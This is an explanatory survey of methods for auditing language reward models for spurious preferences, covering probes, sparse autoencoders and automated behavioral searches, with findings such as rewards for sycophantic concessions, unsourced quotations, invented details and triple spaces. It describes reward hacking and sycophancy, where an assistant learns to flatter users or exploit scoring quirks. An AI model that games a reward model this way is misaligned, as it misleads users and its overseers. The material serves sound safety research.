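# Auditing language reward models: internal features and probes compared with behavioral examples

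## Reward models, spurious preferences and two ways to audit them

A reward model, which some sources call a preference model, is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how well people would like the response. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The assistant therefore learns to do whatever raises the score, even if that is flattering the user or writing in bold. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

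Auditing a reward model means searching its scores for such faults, ideally before anyone uses them to train an assistant. In an internal audit, auditors read or edit the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce a score. In a behavioral audit, they use only the texts they submit and the scores they get back.

### From text to score

Developers build reward models from pretrained language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models and concluded that they inherit biases as well as representations from the language models they start from. A preference in a reward model's scores may therefore not come from the people who supplied the preference data.

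A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the default design that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, developers put a much smaller output layer in its place. This layer takes the vector h that the network has computed at the last token of the response and returns

r = w · h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights and b a constant. The text affects the score only through h.

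The training data are comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a predicted probability that the annotator picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), with Δ = r(A) − r(B)

The difference Δ is the reward gap. If it is 1.2, then e^(−1.2) is about 0.30, and the predicted preference is 1 / 1.30, or about 77%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.4 gives 92%. The training loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1.2 in favor of A, the loss is 0.26 if the annotator picked A and 1.46 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, which widens the gaps in the direction of the annotators' choices.

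This loss does not depend on why an annotator made a choice. If the chosen responses tend to be longer than the rejected ones, the reward model can lower the loss by scoring longer responses higher, even if no annotator cared about length.

The loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. Scores of 3.0 and 1.8 give the same loss as scores of 103.0 and 101.8, because the gap is the same. Since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Training therefore gives meaning only to the gap between scores for the same prompt, so a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily a better response than tax advice that scores 1.

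In practice, the raw level of a reward model's scores can carry some information about quality. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six open reward models to pick the best 30% of a pool of responses to many different prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change the score differences between responses to the same prompt, and picked again. In this dataset, the second selection was worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. An auditor still has little reason to rely on the raw level, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that it reflects quality.

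Gaps are also hard to compare between reward models. The 77% reading holds only for a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and some reward models learn from ratings of single responses instead. In *reward-lens*, a preprint that presents a software library for looking inside reward models, Nadaf (2026) ran two open models on pairs from the same benchmark. The typical gap was between 4.5 and 9.4 for a Skywork model trained on comparisons, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for ArmoRM, which was trained on ratings.

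### When a preference is spurious

A spurious preference, or bias, is a systematic effect on the score of an attribute that does not make the response better by the auditor's stated standard. A single odd pair of responses does not count. The auditor must supply the standard because useful detail and padding can't be told apart from the score alone. For example, one answer on how to change a tire may be longer than another because it warns the reader to loosen the nuts before jacking up the car, or because it restates the question and wishes the reader luck. A reward model may score either of these longer answers above the short one.

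Researchers have used quite different methods, the simplest of which is a written rule. *BiasReducer* (2026) instructs a language model that rates quality not to raise its rating for greater length, markdown, emoji or flattery alone. Such a rule covers any topic, but somebody still has to decide in each case whether the extra words add anything.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided that judgment by choosing questions with checkable answers. For school mathematics problems, they had a model write a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They hold that a reward model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long. This standard is precise and detects errors in both directions. An older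 model they tested favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them. A developer who thinks brevity is a virtue in itself might call a mild penalty on length correct, but Fein and colleagues count it as a bias once it puts a short wrong answer above a long right one. The standard's coverage is narrow, since most of what people ask an assistant has no checkable answer.

For open-ended prompts, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) counts an attribute as a bias if it raises the reward model's score on average, but a strong language model acting as judge prefers the response with the attribute less than half the time. This test misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. Wang and colleagues also checked the remaining candidates by hand, which helps remove false positives but cannot recover biases the test missed.

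*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) formalizes the same idea. It divides attributes into causal ones, which are functions of the question and the answer together, and spurious ones, which are functions of the answer alone, and assumes that the true reward depends only on the causal ones. Length, for example, is spurious because anyone can count the words without seeing the question, whereas judging whether the words are useful requires knowing what the user asked. However, the theory starts from attributes already sorted into the two groups, and auditors are likely to disagree about how to sort them.

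Given a standard, the auditor needs a way to vary one attribute and hold the rest still. The usual tool is a contrast pair: two responses meant to differ in one attribute only. Fein and colleagues tested for hedging with pairs in which one response gives the answer directly and the other puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it. Averaging over many prompts and pairs gives the effect of the attribute:

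effect of attribute = average of [ r(response with it) − r(response without it) ]

Wang and colleagues use this measure, and its accuracy depends on how well each pair isolates the attribute being tested. It is easy to add a prefix without changing the rest of a response. Making a response friendlier or more detailed usually also changes its length, its vocabulary and some of its claims, so the average gap mixes all of these effects. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits and used rewriting models from three companies, reasoning that different rewriters are less likely to introduce the same accidental change.

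### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

An internal audit examines activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. The vector h that feeds the output layer is one of them. The Skywork model that Nadaf examined has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each. A toy model with two numbers per token is enough to show the methods. Its output weights are w = (0.4, 0) and its constant is b = 0, so an activation of (5, 5) gets a score of 2.0 and an activation of (2, 1) gets 0.8.

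A linear probe is a direction in activation space that indicates whether an attribute is present. The auditor names the attribute first and collects examples with it and without it. Fein and colleagues then take the difference of the two average activations and scale it to length one:

p = (mean of h with the attribute − mean of h without it) / (length of that difference)

Suppose two long answers in the toy model have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two short ones have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the probe p = (0.6, 0.8). The auditor reads the probe by taking its dot product with each activation, p · h, which is 5.8 and 7.0 for the long answers and 0.8 and 2.0 for the short ones.

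The same direction allows an ablation, which means setting a feature to zero, or removing a direction, and recomputing the score. For a probe the formula is

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The long answer at (5, 5) and the short one at (2, 1) have a reward gap of 1.2, which gives the predicted preference of 77% from before. Removing p moves both activations to (0.8, −0.6), so the gap falls to zero and the predicted preference to 50%. Ablation can also remove something the auditor wanted to keep. If a correct answer is at (3, 1) and an incorrect one at (2, 1), ablation shrinks their reward gap from 0.4 to about 0.26, because the direction for correctness overlaps with the direction for length.

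A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, with few of them active at once. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list z of feature values, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(E h + e), ĥ = D z + d

Here E and D are learned matrices, e and d learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is a dictionary direction. A feature is one entry of this dictionary. Training minimizes

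loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute feature values, and it pushes most of those values to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, used a loss of this form. Ideally, the loss would penalize the number of active features, but a count has no useful gradient for training. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the sum as a differentiable approximation to that count.

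In the toy model, let the dictionary hold three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be reconstructed exactly by using the first direction 3 times and the second 4 times, with a penalty of 7λ, or by using only the third direction 5 times, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favors the single feature because its penalty is lower. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature values. If its encoder takes the dot product of (3, 4) with each direction, it gets 3, 4 and 5. With K = 1 it keeps the 5, and the decoder returns (3, 4).

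Real dictionaries are much larger. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 times as many features as there are numbers in an activation. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that is 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time. Nobody reads that many features by hand, so researchers usually label them with a language model, as *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes. They give the model texts on which a feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and the model proposes a label. They then test this label as a hypothesis about the feature by measuring how well it predicts the feature's values on other texts.

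If the autoencoder reads a reward model's final activation h, the score can also be split by feature. Each feature contributes its value times the dot product of w and its dictionary direction, and the rest of the score is a constant plus a term for the reconstruction error. In the toy model, the third feature contributes 5 × 0.24 = 1.2. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose output layer reads the feature values directly, so all of the reward can be attributed to features.

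### What an audit can do, and what access it takes

Auditors may look for a bias that nobody has named (discovery) or measure one that somebody already suspects (confirmation). They may also try to locate the cause inside the model, or to repair it.

Peng and colleagues distinguish discovery, where the concept is an output of the method, from confirmation, where it is an input. They argue that sparse autoencoders are strong at discovery even though simpler methods have beaten them at detecting concepts named in advance. Most of their evidence comes from ordinary language models and collections of text, so it gives a reason to expect the same of reward models but does not show it. Discovery is also possible without using a model's internals. Wang and colleagues had a language model read scored responses and propose attributes that seemed to go with high scores, then tested the proposals with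 contrast pairs.

Locating a cause requires internals, but it is easy to get wrong because a part's contribution to the score can differ from the effect of changing that part. Nadaf compared the two across the 64 sublayers of each of two reward models. The contribution was the sublayer's output multiplied by w, and the effect was the change in score after swapping in the sublayer's activations from the worse response. The two rankings did not agree, with average correlations of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, a sublayer in the last layer had the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but swapping late sublayers barely changed the score, while swapping one in the first layer moved it by 30 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths compensate for a missing late sublayer, whereas everything downstream depends on the early ones. The test used only one pair for each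 of three categories and looked at whole sublayers, so the exact correlations are not very reliable. The same problem applies to sparse features, at least in any layer before the last. A large contribution suggests that the score may depend on a feature, but an ablation is needed to show that it does.

Any of these methods can lead to a repair. Fein and colleagues remove a probe direction, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suppresses selected sparse features, and Zhang and colleagues change a feature's weight in the output layer. A developer who has only the scores can still subtract a penalty for length, but must assume how length and reward are related.

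A behavioral audit requires only the ability to submit text and read the score. An internal audit requires the weights, so, as Nadaf notes, it cannot be run on proprietary reward models available only through an interface. Some searches for revealing examples also require the weights. One procedure in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses gradients of the score to choose which words to paraphrase. Anyone could submit the resulting pair of texts, but an outsider without the weights could not find it this way. Some developers replace the reward model with a judge that writes out a verdict in words. Such judges have no scalar output layer, so these methods apply to them only in part.

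## Inspecting sparse features without a suspected bias

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to look for unsuspected biases by finding the features that move the score most, reading the texts that activate them, and asking whether a good reward model's scores should depend on those features. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) tried this on an open reward model and found several preferences that few developers would want. Two later projects, SAFER and SARM, also used sparse features to interpret reward models, but mostly reported unsurprising concepts.

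### From 32,000 features to a shortlist

The reward model had about seven billion parameters. Its developers started from GPT-J, a language model released in 2021, and trained it on most of Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset. This dataset contains about 160,000 pairs of assistant responses, each labeled with the response people preferred. Brinkmann trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations at each of layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, with about 32,000 features per layer.

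Riggs then scored the dataset and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps between the preferred and rejected responses. Something in these pairs clearly had a strong effect on the score, so they are a sensible place to look. But they are little more than 1% of the data, and a feature that matters only in close comparisons would not show up in them.

The obvious way to find the important features is to ablate each one and recompute the score, but with 32,000 features this takes 32,000 runs of the model for every batch of text. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give a general formula, which for setting a single feature value zᵢ to zero becomes

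estimated change in score = −zᵢ × ∂r/∂zᵢ

The second factor is the slope of the score r, meaning how fast the score changes when zᵢ changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes during training, gives the slope for every feature in a single backward pass. If a feature has the value 3 and the slope is −0.4, the formula predicts that removing the feature will raise the score by 1.2.

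The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero. Suppose a feature lowers the score by 0.4 as its value rises from 0 to 1, but has no further effect above 1. At a value of 3 the slope is zero, so the estimated change is zero, although removing the feature would raise the score by 0.4. Another version, based on integrated gradients, needs more computation because it averages the slope over several points between the current value and zero. With four points, at 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25, the average slope is −0.2 and the estimate is 0.6. This is too high, but large enough for the auditor to notice the feature.

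Marks, Rager and colleagues found that, in a small language model, the simple estimate was accurate for most sparse features but too low in the earliest layers. Riggs and Brinkmann used the version with four points to pick 300 of the 32,000 features, then ablated those 300 one at a time to measure their real effects. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate every feature. Ablating the shortlisted features reveals which estimates were too high, but this method misses any feature whose estimate was too low to make the shortlist.

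### Penalties and rewards nobody had asked for

One shortlisted feature was active on the words "I don't know". In one pair from the dataset, removing it raised the preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and didn't change the rejected response's score, since the feature wasn't active there. That increase of 1.23 is large for one feature, given that the model's average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 1.36 over the pairs it was trained on.

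Riggs followed up with his own prompts. In a test where "I don't know" was the intended answer, that answer scored −7.19, lower than both an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France and a joke about the user's mother. Removing the feature closed only part of the gap. Some of the rest came from punctuation, which raised the score by itself.

Repeated text also lowered the score. Riggs tested this with five questions and four paraphrases of the answer, and found that ablating one feature had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on the control responses. Ablating a second feature, active on the punctuation after a repeated passage, closed most of the remaining score gap in one example, but across all the prompts some of the gap remained even after he ablated several more.

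URLs lowered the score through separate features active on "https", the slashes, the dots and "com". Made-up URLs scored below an unrelated fact about Paris, which Riggs called clear misalignment. That example is debatable, since an invented link may harm a user more than a true but irrelevant fact. But a penalty on the characters of a URL will also lower the score of correct links, which is harder to defend.

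The oddest finding was that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably, although the user had not thanked anyone. Riggs traced the effect to four features, covering "Thank you", "No problem" after a thank-you, the word "problem" in that phrase, and the punctuation after "thank you". Ablating all four lowered the score, but it fell to the level of the plain answer in only two of the variants he tried. Responses also scored much higher if they told the user "You're right" and admitted a mistake. This held for four factual questions, and ablating three features removed only part of the gain.

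Several features were active on the names of films and famous people and appeared to affect the score, but Riggs could not write prompts that exploited them. He guessed that they actually belonged to a group of features for items in a list, but did not test this. The autoencoders for later layers were also harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less accurately. He suggested that activations late in a reward model may not be sums of a few directions. This is inconvenient for auditors, because the last layer is the only one where they can split the score by feature without ablations.

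The thank-you reward and the penalties on URLs and repetition count as discoveries. The reward for conceding error is less surprising because it is a form of sycophancy, which Riggs and Brinkmann name at the outset as something developers should check for.

### Would reading the examples have been enough?

A commenter on the post asked whether the features had revealed anything that developers' usual method would have missed. This is probably the most important objection to the post. Developers already look at high-scoring responses, notice that they are, for example, longer or contain "thank you" more often, and then edit a response to see whether its score changes. This method needs no autoencoder, and the commenter noted that people at AI laboratories had used it to find strong spurious preferences, including the one for length.

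Riggs had not run the comparison, and he listed a baseline as future work. He replied that features help to suggest hypotheses and isolate effects. For example, an auditor who shortens a response to test for a length preference may unknowingly delete the final full stop, and a list of the features that changed between the two versions would reveal this. This is a good argument for using features to check a contrast pair, but a weaker one for using them to find biases. Riggs himself thought his current method was unlikely to find spurious features over a large dataset without supervision.

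Another commenter counted strings in the HH training set. "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the dispreferred response in 940. For "I don't know" the counts were 165 and 230. If a reward model could use only the presence of the URL, its Bradley-Terry loss over the URL pairs would be lowest when it scored the response with the URL lower by ln(940/199), or about 1.55. The same calculation for "I don't know" gives only 0.33. Riggs measured a much larger effect, 1.23, for the "I don't know" feature, but he was looking at the examples where removing it mattered most, and the feature may not be active on every occurrence of the phrase.

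The counts show that anyone who could search the data could have seen the URL penalty without access to the model. However, the commenter knew which string to search for because the features had pointed to it. The 1,139 pairs with a URL in only one response make up about 0.7% of the dataset, so someone reading 200 random pairs would expect to see one or two. Reading the pairs with the largest gaps might have worked better, but nobody tried it.

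The same commenter doubted that the tests showed how the reward model treats realistic responses. In 199 pairs the URL penalty pushes the reward in the wrong direction, and other features may correct for it there. Riggs agreed that unfamiliar text probably explained the thank-you reward, because as far as he knew, the assistant in the dataset never says "Thank you" and then answers itself. The fault could still do harm, because reinforcement learning can lead an assistant to write text unlike anything in the preference data. A third commenter therefore thought it vital to keep the assistant close to its starting point during training.

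These findings all come from a weak reward model. Riggs blamed an inconsistent dataset and an old base model for much of what he found, and said he would be very surprised to see the same faults in the preference model behind ChatGPT.

### SAFER: starting from safety

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, named their concept in advance. They trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through each model. For every feature they added up its values over all the preferred responses (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

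s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from dominating. With C = 200, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets a score of 0.33, while one with totals of 3 and 1 gets 0.01, although the ratio is the same.

GPT-4o then read the texts on which the top features were active and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Only the 32 features rated 5 were kept. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

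Shi and colleagues state that this filter is meant to remove patterns that separate preferred from rejected responses but are unrelated to safety. An auditor looking for spurious preferences wants to find these patterns, so they would start with the list of discarded features. For example, if the preferred responses in these datasets tended to open with a stock apology, the feature for that apology could get a high s and be discarded.

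The score s also describes the data more than the reward model. It compares responses that annotators preferred with responses they rejected, and a feature's value can differ between the two without affecting the reward. Shi and colleagues did run a small causal test, which they call preliminary, on one feature that is active on refusals and on text discouraging violence. Multiplying its value by five raised the reward for preferred responses by an average of 1.04 over 20 safety pairs and 0.02 over 20 ordinary chat pairs.

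Their main evidence comes from tampering with the training data. They gave each pair a safety score, based on how much more active the safe features were in the preferred response and the unsafe ones in the rejected response, per token. They then reversed the labels of the pairs with the highest scores and trained new reward models. For comparison, they reversed random pairs, and pairs chosen by their reward gap. These are the results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with 5% of the labels reversed:

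| Pairs reversed | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen by SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Using the features identified the pairs that mattered for safety training, and hardly any that mattered for chat. Using the text alone worked much worse here. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs from their text, reversing 5% of them left the smaller model's safety score at 91.9 and cut its chat score to 76.8.

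The opposite operation, deleting the pairs with the lowest safety scores, had a modest effect. Deleting 4% of the data raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Some of this gain may be noise, because reversing a random 0.5% of the labels, which should do harm if it has any effect, also raised the smaller model's safety score by 0.9 points.

SAFER therefore confirms that a reward model trained on safety data contains features for safety, and that these features are useful for sorting the data. It did not look for an unknown bias and does not report one, but its examples may hint at one. Shi and colleagues list feature 11702 as an unsafe feature, under the heading "harmful or unsafe content", yet both GPT-4o's explanation and the human one describe text about avoiding harm and showing respect. In one of the two example pairs, a user asks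 how to perform a move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred response explains the move, and the rejected one refuses, saying that it would not be safe or positive. The feature may partly track needless refusals, which an auditor would want to know about. In the second pair, however, people preferred the refusal, so the two examples can't settle the question.

### SARM: a reward model that scores features directly

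Zhang and colleagues took a different route with SARM, the reward model whose output layer reads feature values. They train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, at the last token of each sentence, because they want features for the sense of a passage and not for single words. They then discard all later layers, freeze the autoencoder's encoder, and train the remaining layers and a set of output weights on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is

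r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where zᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ its weight and M the number of features. No part of the network comes after the features, so setting one to zero changes the reward by exactly −zᵢwᵢ. An auditor of this model needs no attribution patching.

This design did not reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the largest SARM model scored 73.6 overall, against 71.8 for a Skywork model with nearly twice as many parameters and 72.3 for GPT-4.1 acting as a judge. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, and training that instead, lowered the score to 68.4. The features evidently carry useful information, but a benchmark of this kind cannot test whether people can interpret them correctly.

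The published labels are about what one would expect. Features with positive weights have names such as "Calculations and programming", "Ethical considerations" and "Guidance and support", while those with negative weights include "Derogatory and offensive" and "Harmful actions and advice". In their one intervention, Zhang and colleagues again confirmed a concept chosen beforehand, in this case safety. They multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety by a constant, which raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and barely changed other scores.

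The example texts show a possible pattern that the labels don't reveal. One text for "Ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The texts for "Guidance and support" include a very similar offer of further help and a "Take care!", and one for "General advice" ends by wishing the user happy reading. All three features raise the reward, so this reward model may favor polite closing lines regardless of what comes before them, which would be a spurious preference by most standards. With about three texts per feature, this is only a guess, but an auditor could easily test it by adding such a line to a few hundred responses.

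### How far to trust a feature's label

A label can mislead even if it fits every text that the labeling model saw, because the feature may be inactive on other texts that the label describes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that training an autoencoder does not guarantee features that match human concepts.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 texts on which it was active, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. They used no feature labels, so a bad label could not be mistaken for a bad feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability.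 Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

Human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the original examples. They gave 83% of genuine examples the same rating, so the failures were not due to flaws in the new texts.

About 6% of the features that looked clear failed to activate on at least half of the examples of what they seemed to represent. That rate is tolerable but probably a best case, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that need a long context, which removed 79% of the features in dictionaries of this size. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues describe one known cause, absorption, in which a general feature such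 as "math" does not activate because a narrower one such as "algebra" activates in its place.

In an audit, ablating a feature with low sensitivity understates the bias it is named after. If a feature labeled "URLs" is active on only half of all URLs, ablating it leaves the penalty on the other half unchanged. Something similar might explain why Riggs could never close his reward gaps completely, although errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction would have the same effect.

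A second autoencoder might not find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the reference, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). For one common type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of recovered features was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. An older type did better, at 28%, 41% and 47%. Reconstruction quality was close to the reference almost from the start, so an auditor can't infer from good reconstruction that the features are stable.

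Weakly matched features could have quite different labels. In one pair, the smaller autoencoder's feature was labeled as medical topics such as cancer, while its closest counterpart in the reference was labeled as mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, the features had almost the same label, which described comparisons such as those followed by "than".

The features an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting point as well as the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points learned substantially different features. They also cite a more reassuring result by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change from run to run carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and fall in groups that span roughly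 the same directions each time. On this view, the information is stable, but the way an autoencoder divides it into features is partly arbitrary.

These studies all used ordinary language models, and the figures may differ for reward models. But Riggs and Brinkmann trained on 125 million tokens, and Shi and colleagues on 100 million before a final stage on preference data, both well short of the 500 million in the reference. Another team auditing the same reward models would probably get a partly different list of features. A bias that appears on only one list may still be real, so its absence from a single list is weak evidence that the reward model is free of it. Training a second autoencoder is a precaution that takes fairly little compute. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues did this in 2023 and kept only the features that two autoencoders of different sizes had in common, though they studied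 Pythia language models tuned by reinforcement learning, not a separate reward model.

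## Searching for biases with chosen examples

An auditor who has only texts and scores can look for unnamed biases with the method a commenter described under Riggs's post. Language models can now do the reading, guessing and editing, which makes it practical to test hundreds of guesses. Wang and colleagues built such a system and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, an open Bradley-Terry reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They also made a first attempt with sparse autoencoders, looking for undesirable features that raised the reward. They found this less fruitful, though they give no figures, and they still consider the approach viable.

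### Proposing and refining candidates

Wang and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 20 kinds of request, such as asking the assistant to debug Python code, give its opinion of a politician, or confirm a conspiracy theory. A language model wrote prompts for each kind, six open models of different sizes answered them, and the reward model scored the answers.

Another language model, the proposer, then read several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and listed attributes that seemed to go with the scores. Its instructions did not mention reward models or biases, because a model told to look for biases might just list ones it had seen in training. Wang and colleagues also reversed the scores, so that the proposer was explaining low scores for responses that had actually scored high, which encouraged it to describe faults.

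After merging similar proposals, they kept 64 candidate attributes per topic and tested each one on a batch of prompts. GPT-5-mini made the contrast pairs by adding the attribute to existing responses. For each attribute A, they measured R(A), its average effect on the reward model's score, and J(A), the share of pairs in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the response with A.

A good candidate has a high R and a low J, so the search favored candidates near the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both numbers. For example, a candidate with R = 0.8 and J = 0.10 beats one with R = 0.7 and J = 0.30. A third with R = 1.5 and J = 0.40 has a better R than the first but a worse J, so among these three, the first and third are on the frontier. A language model wrote four variations of each candidate the search kept, and the cycle repeated. Over five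 rounds, the search tested 320 candidates per topic.

Wang and colleagues tested the remaining attributes on new prompts with two additional rewriting models, and removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge for at least two of the three rewriting models.

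### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

Here are seven of the 17. Each cell gives the results for edits by GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order. The last two rows did not pass the final test.

| Topic of the prompts | Attribute added | Effect on the score | Judge prefers it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on politics | Triple spaces between words | 1.27 / 1.20 / 1.00 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
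| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official, without a source | 1.29 / 1.24 / 1.10 | 18 / 14 / 8 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.84 / 0.95 / 0.57 | 12 / 11 / 12 |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.80 / 3.20 / 2.46 | 21 / 26 / 17 |
| Unethical behavior | Mistakes that get people caught | 1.87 / 1.57 / 0.12 | 23 / 57 / 21 |
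| Python debugging | "Hope this helps!" at the end | 0.96 / 0.93 / 0.88 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Ideas for TikTok | Long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | 6.37 / 0.27 / 0.99 | 33 / 18 / 27 |

The triple spaces surprised Wang and colleagues most. A reward gap of 1.2 means a predicted preference of 77% for text that the judge almost never preferred. The search found this bias partly by luck. One sampled response contained a typo, so the proposer suggested typographical errors. These lowered the score by 0.40, and the first variation on them, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. Both stayed in the search because the judge almost never preferred them and each round discards only some of the candidates. The next variation, extra spaces, raised the score by 0.91.

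The effect also depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues measured it on all 20 topics and found that triple spaces raised the score by 2.37 for conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about consciousness, but lowered it by 2.34 for explanations of science and by 3.68 for workplace emails. The average over the 20 topics is only 0.07, so an auditor who pooled them would have concluded that spacing did not affect the score. Similarly, list formatting had no measurable effect on a broad mixture of 512 prompts (0.02) but a large effect on requests for how-to guides (2.30), where a list is often the better format.

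After the search found the quotation bias, Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favored invented detail in general. In one quotation pair, the original response says that it can't provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the edited version adds that the editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said "That's false." The search had found only this special case, so they wrote the general hypothesis themselves. They told the rewriters not to change whether the response refused. Plausible but false details raised the score by 2.52, a predicted preference of about 93%, while the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs.

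For some of the other findings, the reward model may have been responding to the response becoming longer and less curt, rather than to the specific content added. In the published examples for the quotations, the mental health advice and the mistakes that get people caught, most of the original responses are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that." Adding any sentence to these makes them much longer and less curt. An auditor could test this explanation by adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead.

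None of the sampled responses contained triple spaces, so the preference for them, like Riggs's thank-you reward, concerns text that an assistant may never write. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but still think such biases are worth knowing about.

### Whether refinement helps, and what the search misses

A simpler search would propose 320 candidates at once and keep the best, an approach known as best-of-N. Wang and colleagues compared it with their five-round search and with a three-round version, all testing 320 candidates. To avoid rewarding a search for finding the same bias ten times, they added up the effects with a discount for similarity:

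total = sum over i of R(Aᵢ) × (1 − highest similarity of Aᵢ to any stronger bias)

Two biases with effects of 2.0 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8 therefore count for 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3. On the six topics where the searches found anything, searches with five rounds did best overall, followed by those with three rounds and then best-of-N. The researchers ran each version only once because of the cost, and they say a firm conclusion would need more runs. The history of the triple spaces makes the result plausible, since best-of-N could have found them only if they were among the initial candidates.

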